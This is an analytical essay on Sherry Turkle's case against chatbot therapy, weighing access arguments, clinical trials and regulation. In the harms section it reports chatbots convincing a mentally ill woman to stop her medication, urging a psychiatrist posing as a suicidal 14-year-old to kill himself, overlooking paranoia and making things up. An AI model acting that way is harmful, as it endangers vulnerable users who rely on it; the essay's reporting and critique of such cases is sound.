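Some people believe that chatbots are conscious. In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of Turkle's book, Gleick describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins came to believe this of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, although Claude told him it did not know whether it had an inner life. Gleick regards this as the ELIZA effect. If Dawkins were right, "one-on-none" would be false. Turkle could still say that a conscious program would lack standing because it had never been a child and did not expect to die. But she would then be objecting to the kind of conscious being it was, and people have often misjudged others on such grounds.

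### What patients learn from a machine

The fifth premise is that people who use a chatbot as a therapist, and are satisfied with the performance, develop what Turkle calls "a model of being understood" based on the kind of understanding a machine can provide. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she told Hayes (2026) in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*.

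Cooperman takes two examples from the book. An eight-year-old in Chicago talks to his grandparents in China on the same phone he uses for ChatGPT, and he thinks of them all as personalities he can reach by phone. A man asks his chatbot whether he is emotionally withholding, and Turkle says he trusts it *because* it has no experience of emotions and doesn't care. The second example is more telling for therapy because the man counts the chatbot's lack of a stake as a qualification, while Turkle thinks it disqualifies the chatbot. He has a point, since a wife who finds him withholding is not a neutral judge, but she knows what it is like to live with him and the chatbot has only his side.

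The reunion is weaker evidence. Turkle presents her classmates' requests as a failure to engage with her warning, and she may be right. But the classmates had just seen a telephone hold a conversation for the first time, and wanting to try it does not necessarily mean they had changed their idea of empathy. Turkle herself says that adults have a lifetime of human experience to judge a chatbot's promises by, and her classmates had more of that experience than most adults.

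Studies that follow users over time would provide better evidence. The Academy publication cites a study of adolescents in which 17 per cent showed signs of relying on AI companions at the start and 24 per cent at follow-up. That suggests growing dependence, but it does not show that these teenagers had begun to expect less of their friends. Cooperman also quotes Turkle as saying that "in case after case" the chatbots optimised for empathy and engagement did the most harm, because they overlooked paranoia and disordered thinking. These alarming cases give designers good reason to stop rewarding a program for agreeing with its user, but they cannot show how often such harm occurs. Overlooking paranoia is also a different failure from teaching people to expect too little.

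### Three principles and the word "I"

Turkle draws three practical principles from this. The first is that children should not be consumers of relational AI, meaning AI that presents itself as an alternative to people. When a chatbot says it will always be on someone's side, an adult can compare it with the friend who came along to a doctor's appointment or filled the refrigerator after a death. A child has had little chance to make such comparisons and is still learning what empathy is. After the death of Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a chatbot, Turkle and Pataranutaporn argued in *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot* that presuming a chatbot can care for us "can be dangerous". This principle is the best supported of the three, and it does not depend on knowing what heals adults in therapy.

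Her second principle is to ask of any product whether it enhances inner life or inhibits inner growth. For a therapy chatbot, she asks whether patients become more resilient or only learn to act as if they were "doing better". She applies the same test to "grieftech", programs that imitate the dead, and fears they may let people refuse to say goodbye.

*How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* (So, 2026) reports that Turkle's research associate fed Turkle's memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play her mother, Harriet, who died in 1968 while Turkle was in college. The replies were sentimental and full of clichés. Turkle knew that nobody was there, but she could not take her eyes off the screen and kept asking questions, such as why Harriet had left Turkle's father. Putting such a question into words after more than fifty years might be part of mourning, as it would be in the diary to which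 she once compared ELIZA, or it might be a way of putting mourning off. Whether a chatbot enhances or inhibits a user's inner life is the right thing to test, but the test is hard to apply even to one evening with one user.

The third principle is not to make products that pretend to be people. Turkle objects mainly to programs that use the first person singular. "Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception," she writes in the new book, and she calls this the "original sin" of artificial intimacy. Her Atlantic essay *The Original Sin of AI* uses nearly the same phrase in its title. She thinks a notice that characters are not real people does not help, because everything else about the experience implies that they are.

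The Common Reader's *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make* includes a defence generated by ChatGPT, in which "I" is only "a grammatical convenience" and "I don't know" means the system cannot reliably answer. That is a reasonable reading of "I don't know", but "I'll always be on your side" is much harder to explain this way. ELIZA was already printing "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" in 1966, and Turkle did not object at the time.

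Her own research gives some reason to doubt that changing the pronoun would have much effect. Most of the children in the Cog study went on treating the robot as a playmate even though it could not speak. Still, a developer could easily remove the "I" and test whether users became less attached. A program that taught cognitive behavioural exercises with no name, voice or "I" would meet the third principle, and it would also meet the second if the exercises made people more resilient. An adult could then use it for depression without violating any of Turkle's three principles, although by her premises it would not be a therapist.

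## The case from access to care, the trial evidence and Turkle's reply

Someone who cannot find a human therapist has little reason to care whether a program deserves to be called one. Nearly half of people with a mental illness get no treatment, and those who do wait 48 days on average, according to the introduction to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication in which Turkle set out her argument. "We don't have enough providers," says Jessica Jackson, a Texas psychologist quoted by Fortune (2025). Colby made the same complaint in 1966, when the software he offered was much cruder.

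### A chatbot or nothing

Ateev Mehrotra, a physician who studies health care at Brown University, thinks most people are wrong to compare chatbots with therapists. In Brown University School of Public Health's *The AI therapist will see you now* (2025), he says the usual choice is between a chatbot and doing nothing, because most Americans who need a therapist cannot get one. A chatbot costs little and answers at one in the morning, when a person with an addiction may have a craving and therapists are usually asleep. In a survey he helped conduct in early 2025, 13 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked an AI for mental health advice, as had more than 20 per cent of those aged 18 to 21.

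Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the task force behind the fourth edition of the American manual of mental disorders, goes further in *Warning* (2025). He calls the chatbot sessions he reviewed good and in some cases brilliant, and he doubts that human therapists can compete with chatbots for most patients with milder problems. He also considers them dangerous for people with psychosis, bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts. He says these opinions rest mostly on intuition and experience.

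This argument can hold even if Turkle is right about what a chatbot is. If a program relieves the depression of someone who would otherwise have had no help, the relief is real whether or not the program has lived a life. But the argument depends on the program helping and on the person having had no alternative.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana, told WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI* that she spent 540 hours between October and March talking to a ChatGPT character she had named Bhumi. She credits it with making her well. If she had unlimited money, she would add a human therapist but keep Bhumi, because she may feel low at two in the morning. Friends in America and India also supported her. Some of those 540 hours may have replaced sleep or television, and others phone calls to friends.

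### What the trials compared

The first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot, in 2017, tested Woebot, made by Darcy's company. College students either used it for two weeks or received only information. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* puts the difference in depression at about 0.44 standard deviations in Woebot's favour, which researchers would call moderate. Anxiety did not differ significantly. Woebot shut down in 2025. In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), Frances and a co-author say that small specialist companies' chatbots are less fluent than the big firms' models and so cannot compete with them.

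Therabot, from Dartmouth College, was the first chatbot built on generative AI to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Michael Heinz and colleagues published the trial in NEJM AI in 2025. It had 210 participants and the treatment lasted one month, according to *The Digital Mirror*. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that the participants had depression, anxiety or a raised risk of an eating disorder, and that those who used Therabot improved more than those on a waiting list. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* adds that their working alliance with the program was comparable to that with a human therapist. No group in the trial had a human therapist, so that comparison depends on scores from outside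 the trial. Nicholas Jacobson, who led Therabot's development, also led the trial.

People on a waiting list fill in the same questionnaires as users and get the treatment later. Comparing the two groups shows whether a month with the program is better than a month of waiting, which is close to Mehrotra's question, but it does not show what causes any difference. Users also get a daily routine and the hope that comes with starting treatment, and a good workbook might provide both. Waiting is not quite the same as having nothing, either. People often sign up when they feel worst and then recover somewhat anyway, while others may stop looking for help because they know treatment is coming.

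A Swedish trial shows how much a control group can matter. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to one of two AI therapists or to a waiting list for four weeks. One program used cognitive behavioural therapy, and the other used psychodynamic therapy, a descendant of psychoanalysis that looks for hidden feelings and repeated patterns in relationships. Both therapy groups improved by more than 0.7 standard deviations, but the waiting-list group improved by 0.54, and neither program did significantly better than the waiting list at the end of treatment. A month later, only the psychodynamic program did.

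### AI against human therapists

A larger trial from the same group, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), compared AI with people directly. It tested a nine-week online course with 263 adults. Four groups received weekly written feedback on their homework from either a therapist or a language model. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about the source and deceived the rest. A fifth group took the course without feedback, and a sixth was put on a waiting list. A psychologist checked every AI message before it was sent and changed none of them.

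In Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), average scores on a 0-to-68 social anxiety scale fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with human feedback. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Participants rated their alliance with the writer of the feedback about equally whether it was an AI or a human, and regardless of which they thought it was. Some who received AI feedback replied that nobody had ever understood them so well.

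This does not prove that the AI was as good. The researchers had decided in advance to call it "non-inferior" only if they could rule out its being more than 3.3 points worse. Their results were compatible with anything from 3.6 points better to 5.9 points worse. The range was this wide partly because they stopped the trial early, with 263 people instead of the planned 480. The treated groups together did far better than the people on the waiting list, but they included people who had the course without feedback, so the whole effect cannot be attributed to the AI.

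The human therapists also had a very limited role. They wrote to each patient about once a week, and ten of the thirteen were students in their last term of clinical training. Turkle could fairly object that a therapist who only comments on homework has already given up most of what she values in therapy. Even so, stronger alliance predicted later improvement in this trial, and improvement did not predict stronger alliance. That fits her view that the relationship helps to heal, but it is hard to reconcile with her view that only a person can provide such a relationship.

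Pooled results are less encouraging than the best single trials. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a review of 20 trials of generative AI. The average benefit for depression was small, at 0.21 standard deviations, and under a stricter statistical method the range of plausible values included zero. Anxiety did not improve significantly. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients for more than three months.

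How much a chatbot appears to help depends on the control group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that chatbots improved depression in university students by 0.41 standard deviations compared with controls who got little or nothing. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable advantage. So a chatbot probably helps somewhat with depression compared with waiting, but researchers have not shown that its more sophisticated features are the reason.

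### Whether the trials measure the right thing

Turkle does not dispute studies in which people feel better after talking to a machine. But a loneliness score taken after a chat does not measure the capacity for relationship that she considers the aim of therapy.

Levenson, the psychologist whose therapy bot said "Gosh", describes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication how one might measure it. Researchers who study couples use questionnaires but don't fully trust them, because some couples say they are happy when people around them know they are miserable. So the researchers also watch couples talk, compare how often each partner shows positive and negative emotion, and track whether the relationship lasts. A trial could do the same with patients and their partners or friends a year after therapy ends. If chatbot users had become worse partners or friends, Turkle would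 have the evidence she needs.

Human therapy would also have trouble passing this test, since researchers usually judge it by symptom questionnaires too. In her 2016 essay for Psychotherapy Networker, Turkle describes a hospital social worker whose clinic would lose its funding unless she could show results. The social worker thought her measures left out the main thing she gave people. "My patients feel in a relationship," she said, and she counted that as success. Turkle sympathises with her, but some of the Swedish patients also felt deeply understood when the writer was a language model. Turkle would have to treat a patient's feeling as evidence of success in the clinic and as evidence of deception in the trial. Her premises allow this, but then the patient's report no longer helps to decide who is right.

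The Swedish trials also measure something closer to Turkle's aim than the loneliness studies do. Their main questionnaire covers fear of criticism and avoidance of social situations. People whose scores fall are reporting that they find it easier to be around others, which is at least part of a capacity for relationship.

### From "better than nothing" to "better"

In the same 2016 essay, Turkle describes how therapists talked about treating patients over Skype. At first they called it "better than nothing". Gradually they began to present it as being as good as meeting in person, or even better. One analyst told her that her video sessions felt "more intense" than sessions in her office. Turkle answered that being online makes people hypervigilant, so a session may feel intense without being deeper.

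She is right that the argument tends to drift, and it has done so with chatbots. Mehrotra claims only that a chatbot may be better than nothing, while Frances expects chatbots to win most of the healthier patients. Even the university's headline on the six-group trial says anxiety improved "almost equally" with either source, although the researchers had not established that AI was as good. (Per Carlbring, who led the trial, says plainly in the same article: "We have not shown that AI can replace psychologists.")

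People's claims can also drift because they have learned something. In their paper on that trial, Hlynsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which online cognitive behavioural therapy with a human guide worked as well as face-to-face treatment. Therapists who first thought of it as a stopgap and later called it equivalent were following the evidence. This evidence does not support psychoanalysis over Skype, which is a different treatment. The drift is a mistake when a health service acts on the last claim but has evidence only for the first, which is roughly the situation with chatbots.

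### Harm, and which chatbots cause it

The "better than nothing" argument also depends on the assumption that a chatbot cannot leave people worse off. A caller named Jared told WBUR that a chatbot's instant affirmation was sometimes better than nothing. But he said it made things up after he gave it a lot of information about his divorce, and he often found it more infuriating than going through a crisis alone.

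The worst reports, much more serious, include cases from late 2024 to mid-2025 that Frances and his co-author collected in *Psychiatric Times*. ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. A psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old to test ten chatbots, and several urged him to kill himself. Frances and his co-author call their evidence anecdotal, and it concerns the models of that period. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a broader review from August 2026, which listed 22 types of mental health harm from 119 papers but could not establish how often the main ones occur.

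Mehrotra and his colleagues asked several chatbots questions about suicide hundreds of times. The chatbots almost always refused to answer the most dangerous questions or recommended a hotline. The researchers did not test conversations of a thousand messages, where Mehrotra suspects the safeguards may fail. Refusals can also hurt users. People with addictions told his team that being cut off felt like a best friend walking out in the middle of a confession.

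The trials provide little evidence about the people most at risk. Both Swedish studies excluded anyone with severe depression or a substantial risk of suicide. In the four-week study, encryption kept the conversations on participants' phones, so the researchers relied on users to flag bad replies. Nobody flagged any, but users are unlikely to flag replies that encourage their delusions.

Darcy answers that critics blame one kind of product for the faults of another. A purpose-built mental health chatbot delivers a defined treatment, while a companion chatbot sells the bond with the user, so its maker profits when the user cannot leave. Darcy compares this distinction to the rule that your doctor cannot also be your romantic partner. She fears that people will reject tools that work if they don't distinguish between the two kinds of chatbot.

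The distinction is sound, but it leaves out the chatbots people use most. Mehrotra believes, without good data, that most young people who seek such advice go to general-purpose programs like ChatGPT, which are not designed as treatment or mainly as companions. The American Psychological Association (2025) has warned that these programs were not created to deliver mental health care. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the association, told WBUR in 2025 that rigorously tested, regulated chatbots might well come but were not yet on the market.

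This weakens the access argument more than anything Turkle says about empathy. The argument rests on the availability of ChatGPT, which is cheap and available at two in the morning, but its evidence comes from supervised programs that most people cannot use. The underlying model need not be special, since the six-group trial used OpenAI's models and the four-week trial used Anthropic's Claude. But the researchers gave the models a treatment to follow, screened the patients and had the replies checked, and someone who opens a general chatbot at night gets none of that.

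### Who should pay for therapists

Turkle's most direct reply to the argument from shortage is that the shortage results from choices about money. In her response for the Academy, she says that the resources now going into AI for mental health could "train an army of mental health professionals" and rebuild community spaces. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*, Laine Perfas (2026) quotes her as saying that of course there are too few people in these jobs "if you take away all the funding" and build data centres. She also thinks that technology companies make loneliness worse and then sell a remedy for it.

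Turkle's argument offers very little to a patient who needs help this year. Training a therapist takes years, and cancelling a chatbot does not move its investors' money into a clinic. Even with more therapists, patients would still have some bad nights when none was available. But Colby argued for computer therapy sixty years ago because therapists were scarce, and they are still scarce. If decisions are always based on what this year's patients need, nobody will ever train the additional therapists. Her argument is strongest against governments and insurers, because they decide whether to pay for a person or a program.

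Carlbring suggests that a psychologist may be able to help more patients if AI drafts the feedback and the psychologist approves it. Feedback in online therapy takes about 20 minutes per patient each week, so this could save considerable time. Turkle would still object to the ghostwriting, but a person would remain responsible for the patient.

Daniel Barron, another contributor to the Academy publication, worries about a two-tier system in which the well-off get human care assisted by AI and everyone else gets only the AI. Mehrotra could answer that the lower tier now gets nothing, so a program would be an improvement. That is true only if the program adds to what poorer patients already have. If an insurer uses it as a reason to stop paying for therapists, some patients will lose a human therapist and get a chatbot instead. So far, the improvement has gone mostly to better-off people. A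 2023 Pew survey cited by the Academy found that only 4 per cent of American adults had used purpose-built tools, and that use was higher among those with more money and education.

### The law

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The Week's *How might AI chatbots replace mental health therapists?* describes a narrower California bill against AI that pretends to be a certified health provider. The governor signed it in October 2025.

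Darcy points out that a companion app that promises to cure loneliness falls outside the Food and Drug Administration's authority, because loneliness is not a diagnosable disorder, while a company that claims to treat depression faces a long and expensive approval process. State bans on AI therapy may widen this gap, because they apply most clearly to companies that admit to offering therapy. Mehrotra has suggested licensing chatbots much as states license clinicians, with tests of competence, repeated checks as new uses appear, and liability for malpractice.

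Turkle has shown limited interest in such rules. After Sewell Setzer's death, Turkle and Pataranutaporn called talk of guardrails and age requirements "worthy" but said it distracted from the more important truth that artificial intimacy cannot replace human connection. Yet her first principle is that children should not use relational AI at all, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply that without an age requirement.
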